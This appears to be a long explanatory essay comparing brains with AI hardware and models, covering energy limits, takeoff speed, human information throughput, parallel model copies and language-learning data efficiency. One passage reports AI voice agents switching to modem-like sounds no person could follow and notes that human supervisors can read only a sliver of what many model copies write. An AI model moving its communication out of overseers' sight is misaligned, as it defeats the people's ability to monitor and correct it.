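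The critics had the stronger argument here, because moving a bit does not erase it. DaemonicSigil gave the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. The physicist Steven Byrnes pointed out that when the voltage at one end of a short wire on a chip rises, it rises along the whole wire almost at once. No part of the wire copies a bit from its neighbour, so sending the bit does not require a series of erasures. Another contestant calculated the losses in 100 metres of ordinary coaxial cable and got about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 200 times less than Cannell's lower figure. The cable is as thick as a thumb, too thick to wire a chip or a brain, but it shows that Cannell's figure is not a limit set by physics.

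*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* announced four winners, including Byrnes and DaemonicSigil. The organiser, a self-described layman, had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view but had become much more sceptical and thought the tile model was probably wrong. The prizes were for new technical arguments, and the judging did not decide who was right.

During the debate, Cannell conceded that he should speak of limits for "conventional computation", meaning irreversible machines of the kind people know how to build. His claim is therefore about a *design limit*. It may be roughly right for machines that compute with noisy particles at body temperature and send signals down thin, lossy wires. Machines that use superconducting wires, light or reversible circuits need not have this limit, although none of these is yet practical for a general-purpose computer the size of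 a brain.

### Comparing a chip with a brain

Nvidia's B200, an AI chip that data centers began installing in large numbers in 2025, draws about 1,000 watts and can perform up to 4.5 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That is about 0.2 trillionths of a joule per operation, or 75 million times the Landauer limit. The V100, the older chip that Carlsmith used for comparison in 2020, used about 3 trillionths. Part of the improvement comes from using less precise numbers. A synaptic event in the brain uses between 0.02 and 0.2 trillionths of a joule if neurons fire about once a second, and up to 2 trillionths if they fire less often.

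These figures are not directly comparable, even though they look close, because an operation on a chip differs from an event at a synapse. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes a person several minutes and an enormous number of spikes, while a chip does it in a single step. Conversely, imitating one synaptic event might take many chip operations. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking how many bricks a steel bridge is equivalent to. That question has no clear answer, but one can still ask how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge that did the same job.

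He therefore asks how many FLOP per second would be enough to do everything the brain can do. A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation. In the method he trusts most, he allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike arriving at a synapse, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

Another of Carlsmith's methods estimates the calculations needed to imitate one part of the brain, then scales that number up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's detection of edges and movement takes a billion calculations a second, which implies 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain. But neural networks that predict the retina's actual signals need 10,000 to 100,000 times as many calculations as Moravec's estimate, which scales up to 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith gives this method less weight, partly because the retina is unlike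 the rest of the brain and partly because the networks may use far more calculations than necessary.

Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough, and less than 10 percent likely that it would take more than 10^21. He consulted more than 30 experts and found no consensus.

The energy comparison depends almost entirely on which of these numbers is right:

| FLOP per second needed to match the brain | Power a B200 would use for them | Compared with the brain's 20 watts |
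|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2 watts | a tenth |
| 10^15 | 220 watts | 11 times |
| 10^17 | 22,000 watts | 1,100 times |

So the brain could be ten times less efficient than a 2025 chip or a thousand times more efficient, and nobody knows which.

The table also makes the chip look more efficient than it is, because its figures are for a chip that is always busy and exclude the energy used for cooling and for other machines in the data center. Memory is a larger problem, because a chip has to fetch most of its values from separate memory, whereas a synapse stores a value and computes with it in the same place. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites estimates that adding two 32-bit numbers can take about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take 64,000 times as much. AI companies reduce this energy use by fetching a value once and using it for many customers'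 requests at the same time.

At one byte per connection, a network with as many connections as the brain has synapses would fill the memory of roughly 500 to 5,000 B200 chips. Cannell observed that a cluster that size could run more than one copy of the network at once. He estimated that about a thousand chips of the kind available in 2021 could hold a brain-sized network and run a thousand copies of it, using about a kilowatt for each copy.

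### Whether an efficient brain means a slow takeoff

Cannell's interest in this comes from a debate about takeoff, the step from AI that is about as capable as people to AI that is far more capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, had said that the brain is about a million times less energy-efficient than thermodynamics allows. If that is right, hardware could still improve by that much after AI matches the brain, and AI systems might do the engineering themselves in a short time. Cannell reasons that if the brain is already near the practical limit, AI that matches it will have used up most of the possible gains, and takeoff will be slower.

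Electricity is cheap compared with skilled work, so energy is not the main thing holding AI back. One commenter in the prize discussion imagined an AI server that matched a person but used a thousand times as much power as a brain. It would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs two dollars an hour at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, well below the minimum wage in most rich countries. The average American also uses far more power than a brain does, about nine kilowatts around the clock, counting heating, transport and industry.

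Companies can also make up for lower efficiency by using more power. A one-gigawatt data center, a size that AI companies are now building, draws as much power as 50 million brains. Even if its machines were a thousand times less efficient than brains, it could run the equivalent of 50,000 brains day and night. At Cannell's own figure of a kilowatt each, it could run a million.

Better software can make a task faster without any gain in the hardware's energy efficiency. Finding a name in an alphabetical list of a million people takes half a million checks on average if you read from the top. If you open the list in the middle, see which half the name must be in and keep halving, it takes about 20, which makes the search 25,000 times faster on the same hardware. The Landauer limit doesn't restrict improvements of this kind, though nobody knows whether any this large remain to be found for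 reasoning or planning.

Cannell thinks that the brain's software is good too. He points out that people recognise objects in so few steps that they could hardly use fewer, and that artificial neural networks trained on images tend to develop features like those in the brain's visual areas. He admits that this argument is "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware. Both examples come from vision, which evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve. He accepts that there is a strong case that the brain is inefficient at newer tasks, such as multiplying large numbers. He leaves out the methods that people learn and invent, such as those used to discover theories in physics, although these methods may matter more for takeoff than object recognition does.

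His best argument for a gradual takeoff is about the supply of chips and has little to do with the brain. He replied to critics in 2023 that the world made only a few hundred thousand high-end AI chips a year, and that factories could not quickly make many times more. Nvidia now sells millions a year, but building a chip factory still takes years, which could slow down an AI system that needed far more hardware.

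Cannell's calculations count most strongly against the scenario in which an AI system quickly designs conventional hardware a million times more efficient than the brain and moves onto it. They also matter for machines that carry their own power. A humanoid robot with a two-kilowatt-hour battery could run a 20-kilowatt computer for only six minutes, so it would need a much more efficient computer or a radio link to a data center.

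## How fast people think and act

The brain can run on 20 watts partly because it works slowly. A typical neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, fires a few times a second, and the fastest neurons fire several hundred times a second. The transistors in an AI chip switch about two billion times a second. Signals travel at about one metre a second along the thinnest nerve fibres and about 100 along the thickest, while an electrical signal in a cable travels at about 200 million metres a second. Signals in a chip's thinnest wires are slower than in a cable but still far faster than in any nerve.

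According to *There Are Conscious and Unconscious Agendas in the Brain*, a signal from the retina takes at least 0.06 seconds to excite the visual cortex, and an adult needs about 0.2 seconds to make the simplest movement in response to something seen. In that time, a car on a motorway travels six metres and a computer chip goes through 400 million cycles.

A delay can also slow a response by more than its own length, because a strong correction based on old information overshoots. *Effects of sensorimotor delays and muscle force capacity limits*, a 2026 modelling study, simulated animals regaining their balance after a push. When the animals relied on sensory feedback, recovery took nearly eight times as long as the delay.

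### Why neurons cannot be much smaller or faster

Nerve signals depend on ion channels, tiny valves in the cell's surface that let charged atoms through. The valves are so small that heat alone can open or shut them. Making them more reliable takes more energy, as it does with bits in a computer. Neurons therefore use many unreliable valves, so that a few errors rarely matter.

Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* describes calculations by Simon Laughlin and colleagues of how thin an axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signals, can be. An axon 150 to 200 nanometres across has so few ion channels that one opening by accident can set off a signal the neuron never sent. The brain's thinnest axons probably produce about six such false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Other calculations put the smallest usable axon nearer 100 nanometres,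 but either way the thinnest axons in the cortex have little room to shrink.

Thicker axons carry signals faster but use more energy. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes its signals only about 40 percent faster. At that rate, a tenfold increase in speed requires an axon 100 times as wide that uses 100 times as much energy. In axons with a fatty insulating layer, speed rises roughly in proportion to width, but these axons also take up much more space as they get faster.

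Adding neurons makes the delays worse, because signals in a larger brain have further to go. As brains grow from one species to the next, axons thicken, but not enough to offset the extra distance, and wiring fills a growing share of the brain. If the bundle that joins the two halves of the brain thickened enough to offset it, the bundle would push the halves so far apart that the gain in speed would be lost. Primates avoid some of this delay because their neurons stay small as their brains grow. A rodent with as many neurons as a person, by contrast, would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

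Laughlin expects diminishing returns rather than a hard stop, so evolution might still find small improvements. But the brain's speed limit is a very clear case of a design limit, because it comes from ion channels and wet fibres, which computers do not have. Chips have speed limits too, though these are millions of times higher than the brain's. Heat has kept chips to a few billion cycles a second for about two decades. Light travels only 15 centimetres during one cycle of a chip running at two billion cycles a second, so distant parts of a large computer have to wait for each other's signals.

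### Ten bits a second

Individual neurons are slow, but the brain as a whole can still be fast because billions of them work at once. Researchers measure a whole person's speed as *throughput*, the number of bits per second that pass from input to chosen action. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed such measurements from most of a century and concluded that human throughput is about 10 bits per second.

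The calculation begins with how uncertain an onlooker is about what someone will do next. If the possible actions have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Only differences that matter to the task count. In typing, that includes which key a person presses, but not whether they hold it for 91 or 92 milliseconds.

A very fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters a word, that is ten keystrokes a second. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each keystroke would carry nearly five bits. But English is so predictable that a character carries only about one bit on average, which gives

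2 words × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits a second

Typists rely on the predictability of ordinary text and slow down sharply when they copy random letters. Most people type more slowly than skilled typists even when the text is ordinary. Zimmer (2024) reports in *The New York Times* that 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study averaged 51 words a minute, or about four bits a second.

To check whether slow fingers were the limit, Zheng and Meister looked for a task in which people take in information first and move later. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. In 2023 Tommy Cherry did this in 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds studying the cube. A cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, or roughly 2^65, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. He therefore took in 65 ÷ 5.5, or about 11.8, bits a second,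 close to the typist's rate, even though he had not yet begun to solve the cube.

Zheng and Meister's other figures vary more than the phrase "10 bits a second" suggests:

| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing ones and zeros for five minutes | 5 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest level | 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | 10–12 |
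| Memorizing a shuffled pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognizing objects at a glance | 30–50 |

Some of the spread comes from how researchers count. The figure of 39 bits a second for speech includes much that a listener could have predicted. If each character counts as one bit, as it does for typing, speech at a comfortable 160 words a minute carries only 13 bits a second. The figure for objects comes from an experiment that showed people 16 drawings for half a second. Most people recognized two. Picking one object out of about a thousand familiar ones takes 10 bits, so recognizing two in half a second works out to 40 bits a second. However, the half second doesn't include the time people needed to answer. It is safer to say that people manage between a few bits and a few tens of bits a second.

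Far more information reaches the eye. Zheng and Meister estimate that each cone, the kind of cell that handles daylight vision, can signal about 100 distinguishable levels and can change about 20 times a second. A standard formula for noisy channels then gives

20 × log₂(100²) ≈ 270 bits a second

The six million cones in an eye could carry at most about 1.6 billion bits a second, over 100 million times the typist's rate, if each received its own rapidly changing signal. In an ordinary scene they carry less, because neighbouring cones receive much the same light. The optic nerve can carry at most about 100 million bits a second. *Vision* (2025) puts its actual traffic at about one megabyte (eight million bits) a second, which is still nearly a million times the typist's rate.

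Systems that make decisions normally discard most of their input. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, sorted pictures of 1.2 million bits each into 1,000 categories, reducing each picture to about 10 bits. Unlike a person, a modern chip can do this for thousands of pictures a second.

### Movement and unreported perception

In a 2025 reply, the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement (reported in Xie and Alanwar, 2026, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*). That control occupies most of the neurons in the nervous system and, according to Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, carries most of a person's information. For example, a person who trips and recovers makes many fast, precise corrections without choosing them.

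Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, roughly estimates that describing a person's posture takes 465 bits a second, assuming 14 groups of joints that can each take ten positions and change position ten times a second. Much of this is not new information, because a walking person's joints move together and their positions a tenth of a second apart are easy to predict. But joints can also take far more than ten positions, which would raise the figure. The true rate for movement is probably well above 10 bits a second, but nobody has a good figure for it.

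*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains how both sides can be right. Someone solving a Rubik's cube chooses a few turns a second. Each turn also involves finger positions, grip and corrections by touch, but these carry out a choice already made, so they don't add to the count. The 10 bits measure how fast people choose. Sauerbrei accepts that much, and told Zimmer that the case for conscious tasks is "pretty airtight."

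A second objection is that people may see far more than they can report. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* describes a classic experiment by George Sperling in which people glimpsed a grid of letters and could name only three to five, although they felt they had seen them all. But if a signal just after the letters vanished indicated which row to report, they could name most of that row, whichever row it was. So nearly all the letters must have been available for a moment. According to *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception*, this memory lasts a few hundred milliseconds. Researchers still disagree about whether people consciously see the extra letters. Either way, most of the letters fade before anyone can use them, so the experiment raises the estimate of how much people take in, but not of how much they can act on.

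People might also learn from their surroundings without noticing. Zheng and Meister respond to this possibility with the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes. If such a kitten's brain learns perfectly that edges lie within a 40-degree range instead of anywhere in 180 degrees, it gains log₂(180 ÷ 40), or about two bits. This calculation works for one simple fact about the world, but it is little help in estimating how much an animal learns in getting to know thousands of objects and places.

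The limit on deliberate choice still holds despite these objections, although its cause is unknown. Slow neurons alone cannot explain it, since a single neuron can transmit about 10 bits a second. People seem to follow only one train of thought at a time. For example, they listen to one conversation at a party, and chess grandmasters examine possible moves one after another. A shortage of neurons seems unlikely to be the reason, because a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can make simple decisions much as monkeys do, and a fruit fly needs fewer than 200,000 neurons, while the front part of the human cortex has enough for 5,000 flies.

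Elon Musk has said that one purpose of his brain implant company, Neuralink, is to help people keep up with AI. Zheng and Meister predict that even with an implant, his brain would still communicate at about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would work just as well. Jiang is less certain, because every measurement so far comes from people using their natural bodies, and the brain might form plans faster than the body can carry them out. But there is no evidence that healthy people produce thoughts much faster than they can already express them.

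### What people can hold in mind

Thinking also depends on working memory, which can hold very few things at once. According to *Artificial Stupidity*, its limit of about seven applies to concepts as well as digits. Many psychologists now put the limit at about four for items that people cannot group together.

People can remember much more when they group items. The digits 1, 7, 7, 6, 1, 9, 4, 5 are eight items to someone who sees only digits but two to someone who sees the years 1776 and 1945. The students who learned to recall more than 80 digits used similar tricks, and chess masters remember positions as familiar clusters of pieces.

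Words and writing extend memory further. Xie and Alanwar describe research on the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no exact number words. The Pirahã can match even a large set of objects one for one, but they make mistakes when they have to remember how many there were. Mathematical notation lets a short name stand for a long definition, which may contain other names. In Mathlib, a library of mathematics written for computers to check, a definition's length on the page stays about the same as the layers of names beneath it increase, but its length with every name spelled out grows exponentially. This lets a mathematician work with an idea that would fill a book if written out in full.

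Notes can store almost any amount, but a person has to read them back at a few tens of bits a second and can still think about only a few items together. Someone who reads a fact on page 3 of a file may not notice that page 300 contradicts it. Some current language models can accept about 750,000 words at once, which would take a person more than 50 hours to read at the usual 238 words a minute. Models use some parts of such a long input better than others, and it is unclear how much a larger working memory alone improves reasoning.

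### Could a digital mind think 10,000 times faster?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that it could, in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They start from transistors that switch at least a billion times a second and neurons that fire at most about 100 times a second. They then allow 1,000 switches, one after another, to do the work of one nerve signal:

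1,000,000,000 ÷ 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10,000

They offer this to illustrate what physics permits, and do not claim to know what fully simulating a neuron would take.

The two speeds are about right. Some neurons fire several times faster than the assumed 100 times a second, but AI chips also run about twice as fast as assumed.

The allowance of 1,000 switches is harder to check. It limits only the steps that must happen in sequence, so a machine could use any number of transistors side by side. A chip can multiply two numbers in a few billionths of a second, so the allowance looks reasonable for passing on a signal. Nobody has an agreed figure for how many steps it takes to determine whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if it were well over 1,000, which is a sensible guess because brains do so much of their work in parallel.

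The argument's main weakness is that the calculation ignores the time needed to move data. Nvidia's B200 chip has about 192 gigabytes of memory and can read about 8,000 gigabytes a second, so reading all of its memory once takes about 24 milliseconds. If a network the size of a brain filled the memory of thousands of these chips, they could use each connection only about 40 times a second. If neurons fire once a second on average and the machine reads a connection only when a signal arrives there, the network could run at most about 40 times as fast as a brain. Spreading the network over more chips would raise this limit by giving each chip less to read, until delays between chips became the main limit.

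A machine that stored each value in the circuit that used it, as a synapse does, would avoid most of this reading. So 10,000 may well be possible for hardware that somebody could design. But Yudkowsky and Soares also say that hardware available in 2025 would be enough for minds overwhelmingly faster than ours. That is plausible for the transistors, but not for the way current AI chips arrange them.

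The calculation also assumes that a digital mind needs about as many steps as a person to reach the same thought. Language models offer only a rough test of this, because they are not copies of brains. A large model typically writes about 100 words a second, or around 500 bits a second by the method used for typists. That is about 40 times as fast as a person comfortably speaks, while a 10,000-fold advantage would mean 27,000 words a second. Speed also seems to explain much of AI's advantage in persuading people.

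Models' lead in writing speed can shrink on hard problems, because they often write out a lot of working first. A model that writes 20 words of working for each word of its answer produces about five words of answer a second, less than twice the speed of speech. A person would also need time to think, so the model may still finish far sooner.

Whole tasks also involve waiting. Suppose a programmer's eight-hour job includes one hour of waiting for tests to run. Someone who thought 10,000 times as fast would finish the other seven hours in about three seconds but still wait an hour for the tests, so the whole job would go only eight times as fast. Laboratory experiments can involve much longer waits. Speed matters most when the whole task happens inside a computer. In StarCraft, a fast-moving strategy game, programs in tournaments play against people only at a rate of actions that people can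 sustain.

### One fast thinker or many copies

Current hardware is better at running many copies of a model than at making one copy very fast. A chip saves both time and energy by using each value it fetches from memory for many conversations at once. Each conversation still gets about 100 words a second, but the chip may produce thousands of words a second in total.

For some work, copies are as good as speed. If a company has 10,000 contracts to search for a certain clause, 10,000 copies that each read one will finish about as soon as a single reader who is 10,000 times as fast. Copies help much less when each step depends on the one before. If a fraction s of the work has to happen in sequence, N copies need

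s + (1 − s) ÷ N

of the time that one copy would take. With a tenth of the work in sequence, 1,000 copies finish only about ten times sooner than one. A single thinker 1,000 times as fast would speed up that tenth as well.

Copies can also make separate attempts at the same problem. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one of 500 independent attempts will succeed. This works only if someone can recognize the right answer. Copies of one model also tend to miss the same things, so their attempts are not fully independent.

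Human organizations already divide work among many minds, but their members can share what they know only as fast as they can speak and read. Copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can send each other whole documents instantly. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between what people sense and what they use would be smaller if they could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits a second. Individual people can't do this, but a company can already run 1,000 copies of a model at once.

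Copies do not need to communicate in a language that people understand. Xie and Alanwar describe a 2025 demonstration in which two AI voice agents were speaking English, detected that they were both machines, and switched to modem-like sounds that no person could follow.

Even when the copies write plain English, people cannot read it all. A supervisor who reads 238 words a minute can read about one word in 25 of what a single copy writes at 100 words a second. With 1,000 copies, that falls to one in 25,000, so the supervisor has to rely on samples, summaries or other AI systems to check the rest.

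## Language: predicting it and learning it from little data

Language models write faster than people and also predict text better. If a newspaper article stops mid-sentence, a model will guess what comes next correctly more often than a human reader. But people need far less data to learn a language. A child becomes fluent after hearing tens of millions of words, while the models that beat people at guessing have trained on billions, and recent ones on trillions.

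### Guessing the next letter

Nobody can predict text perfectly. After "she put the cup on the", the next word is probably "table", but it could be "shelf" or "floor". The *entropy* of text is the average uncertainty that remains for the best possible predictor, measured in bits per character. The one bit per character used earlier for typing is an estimate of this entropy that goes back to a guessing experiment.

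Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) measured how predictable English is by using what every speaker knows about the language. Shannon showed a reader the start of a passage and had them guess the next letter until they got it right. When the reader could see 100 letters of a biography of Thomas Jefferson, their first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

Shannon then recorded only how many guesses each letter took, such as 1, 1, 1, 5, 1, 1, 2. An identical twin of the reader, who would make the same guesses, could recover the passage by stopping after the recorded number of guesses for each letter. The numbers therefore contain all the information in the text. Since most of them are ones, they take far fewer bits to store than the letters would.

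Guess counts give only a range for the entropy, because texts with different entropies can produce the same counts. Suppose a reader is right on the first guess 80 percent of the time and on the second guess the other 20 percent. If every letter has one candidate with an 80 percent chance and another with a 20 percent chance, the entropy is 0.72 bits a letter. If instead 60 percent of the letters are certain and the rest are an even toss-up between two candidates, it is 0.40 bits. With 100 letters of context, Shannon's range was 0.6 to 1.3 bits. The lower figure strictly holds only for a perfect guesser, though Shannon thought it was safe.

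In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King narrowed the range by having people bet on the next letter. Players divided all their money among the 26 letters and the space, and got back 27 times what they had put on the right one. Betting half the money on the right letter indicates one bit of uncertainty, and betting a quarter indicates two. Twelve people spent about five hours each on 75 letters from the same biography. Their scores ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits a letter, and combining their bets gave 1.25.

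Both experiments were small, and Shannon reportedly tested only his wife. *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019) repeated his method with 683 people, who made 172,954 predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The lowest figure measured directly was 1.41 bits, with about 70 letters of context, and extrapolating to unlimited context gave 1.22 bits. The study also found that small samples can make text look more predictable than it is, and that a reliable figure may take about 1,000 predictions at each length of context, compared with Shannon's 100.

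### When models overtook people

In the late 2010s, a neural network scored 1.31 bits on Cover and King's passage, matching their best player. The network had first read the earlier part of the book, which the human players could also consult.

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared how well people and language models guess the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, in text from the web. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and were right 29 percent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-3 was right 56 percent of the time. Even a model about a thousandth of GPT-3's size beat every participant. Practice hardly helped. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26 and 32 percent.

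This gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. They could not tell whether this was because the unfamiliar tokens had confused people or because counting only whole words excludes rare names, which models predict better than people do.

A single best guess also doesn't show how sure the guesser is. In a second experiment, 54 people saw a passage with two possible next tokens, one real and one from a small model, and gave odds on which was real. From these odds, Shlegeris and colleagues estimated how well people would do if they had to give a probability for every possible token. By this estimate, people did worse than GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. But they could choose from only 11 settings between 1 and 99 percent, and some found the scoring confusing, so they probably did worse partly because they had difficulty stating odds.

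Psychologists have a similar problem when they estimate a word's probability by asking many people to complete a sentence and counting the answers. If 40 people answer, a word with a probability of one in a thousand will usually not appear. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) gives this coarseness as one reason why language models' probabilities are better than such counts at predicting how hard a word is for people to read. People's expectations may therefore be finer-grained than these experiments can show.

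Models have improved a great deal since 2022, and there is no reason to think that people have. *Nacrith* (2026), a compression program built around a language model, compressed *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* to 0.918 bits per character, including capitals and punctuation. A conventional program that combines more than 2,000 simpler predictors needed 1.63. But the model had very probably seen the book in training, so its figure probably overstates how well it predicts new text. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) tested how well a 70-billion-parameter model predicted 925 stories from Reddit, and their result works out to roughly 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character. Neither result is directly comparable with the human figures, which come from other texts.

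This lead is weak evidence of skill at other uses of language. GPT-2 predicted text better than people in these tests, but people wrote far more coherent text. Good prediction requires weighing every plausible continuation, including rare names and odd punctuation, while a writer needs to find only one that works.

### Why the true entropy is unknown

A predictor's score only sets an upper limit on the entropy. If a model needs 0.9 bits per character, the entropy is at most 0.9, but a better model might need only 0.7. We could calculate the limit in the earlier coin game because we knew the rule that produced the tosses, but nobody can write down the rule that produces English.

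Predictors also improve when they see more of the text. In Shannon's results, the improvement seemed to level off at about 100 letters. In *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), Scheibner, Smith and Bialek found that models' uncertainty was still falling at about 10,000 characters on web pages and Wikipedia. As the context grew, more and more tokens became almost certain. Wolfgang Hilberg had conjectured that the uncertainty per letter eventually falls to zero. Scheibner and colleagues could not rule that out, though the fall they measured was much slower than his figures implied.

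Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, followed the fall much further, through 12 doublings of the context, in books and scientific documents. They found no sign of a plateau. The gain from doubling a context of length C shrank roughly in proportion to

C^(−η), with η between about 0.27 and 0.38

so each doubling helped about four-fifths as much as the one before. If this went on forever, all further doublings together would be worth only three to five times as much as the last one. The gains would therefore run out, but at a level that depends on how good the model is, so the pattern does not reveal the entropy itself.

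Some of the benefit of distant text comes from the order in which the writer arranged it. When Lufkin and colleagues cut the earlier text into chunks and shuffled all but the last, it helped the models less, even though shuffled text still reveals the topic.

The entropy of English also depends on the kind of text. Poems are harder to predict than web pages, and children's stories are easier. Zhong and colleagues have tried to explain these differences without relying on a model's guesses. They treat a text as an idea that divides into at most K parts, each of which divides again, down to single words, and calculate how many bits it takes to specify a random tree of this kind. K = 4 fits the way fiction divides and gives nearly the same number of bits as the language model did. It is unclear why the two figures should agree, because the tree does not specify the words.

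We can safely conclude that people have not reached the limit of how well text can be predicted. We do not know how far they are from it or how much the best models can still improve.

### How much language a learner needs

By the age of 13, a child in an English-speaking country has heard at most about 100 million words. Scheibner and colleagues note that Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, was trained on up to nine trillion tokens. That is nearly seven trillion words, almost 70,000 times the child's 100 million. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. The leading American companies no longer publish these figures.

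The comparison is unfair for two reasons. A model's training text also covers chemistry, case law and dozens of languages, none of which a 13-year-old has mastered. And a child takes in much more than words. If an eye sends the brain about a megabyte a second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about 58 trillion bytes, more than the roughly 36 trillion in the text used to train Llama 3.2 1B. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, often makes this argument. But much of what a child sees repeats what it saw a moment earlier, and blind children learn to talk without visual input.

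Since 2023, the BabyLM contest has tested how much of the gap comes from the way models learn. Entrants may train a language model on no more than 100 million words, including children's books, film subtitles and speech addressed to children. The organisers reported that the first round's winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The best entry of 2024, GPT-BERT, chose the grammatical sentence from a pair about 86 percent of the time, while individual people agree with that test's answer key about 89 percent of the time. But on a test of basic knowledge about the world, GPT-BERT scored about 58 percent, where guessing would score 50.

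A child's supply of words therefore seems to be enough for a machine to learn most of the grammar, but not what the words are about. No entry in 2024 that trained on images as well as text, which might be expected to help with this, beat the organisers' baseline models. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues had more success in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024). They trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera on one child's head. Given a word and four pictures, the network could pick the matching picture about 62 percent of the time, which is still far from what a two-year-old can do.

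The early BabyLM winners also made hundreds of passes through their training text, while a child hears most sentences once. In 2024, entries that used more computing power generally did better. Since 2025 the organisers have allowed only ten passes through the text.

### Whether evolution counts as data

A newborn's brain is the result of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. *Limits to Learning*, an online essay, describes evolution as a slow form of learning, with individual experience and culture as faster ones. On that view, a child learns quickly because much of the learning already took place as its ancestors evolved.

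But evolution can pass on only what fits in the genome. Three billion letters at two bits each come to less than 800 megabytes, and these have to describe the whole body. Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, takes up about 2.5 gigabytes. The genome can hold a good way of learning and some useful expectations about the world, but it has no room for our ancestors' experiences and contains no English words.

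MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, shows with a coin how such expectations work. A learner that has seen M heads and N tails predicts heads with probability

(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

A blank learner starts by predicting a 50 percent chance of heads. A learner that begins as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails starts at 73 percent. If the coin lands heads 73 percent of the time, the second learner is right from the first toss, while the blank one needs a couple of hundred tosses to get close. If the coin lands heads only 7 percent of the time, the head start makes the second learner's predictions worse. After 1,000 typical tosses, it still predicts 13 percent, while the blank learner predicts 7 percent.

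Whether to count evolution depends on the question. A measure of how efficiently a brain learns in its lifetime should exclude what the brain was born with. But if the question is whether a machine could learn English from 100 million words, it doesn't matter where the brain's head start came from, because engineers may be able to build one into the machine. We could also treat a model's training as its evolution and count only what it learns afterwards. By that measure, a trained model learns very quickly, because it can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

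### What an ideal learner would need

Solomonoff induction is, in theory, the ideal way to learn from data. It gives each computer program that could have produced the data a starting weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits, and drops programs as new data contradict them. Shorter programs start with more weight, so simpler explanations get more weight. If the true source of the data is a program of L bits, the method's total prediction loss, measured in bits, is at most L more than that of a predictor that knew the program from the start, however long the data go on.

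For language, L might be small. Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated in 2019 that an adult speaker has learned about 12.5 million bits about English, mostly the meanings of words. If an ideal learner gained ten bits about the language from every word it heard, it would need only 1.25 million words, an eightieth of what the 13-year-old has heard. But ten bits per word is only an assumption. The ideal learner may need many times more words, because most of the unpredictability in a sentence comes from what the speaker wants to say, which reveals little about English.

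No computer can run Solomonoff induction, because it would have to test infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. Any real learner needs shortcuts, and good shortcuts may require extra data. The method also depends on which programming language the programs are written in. A programming language that allowed a short description of English grammar would give the learner a head start much like the one a child gets from evolution.

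### Chollet's claim that smart people are near the bound

"Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound," François Chollet wrote in March 2026, in posts that Noahpinion quotes. He said people are wrong to think of it as something that can grow without limit, like height. He compared raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where further work changes little once the ball is nearly spherical. He thinks smart people are not quite at the bound, and that machines will also have more speed and memory, though people can mostly get these from tools.

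*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, allowing for what it knew beforehand and how much experience it had. Because this definition subtracts what evolution contributed, it makes people look less efficient than the word counts suggest.

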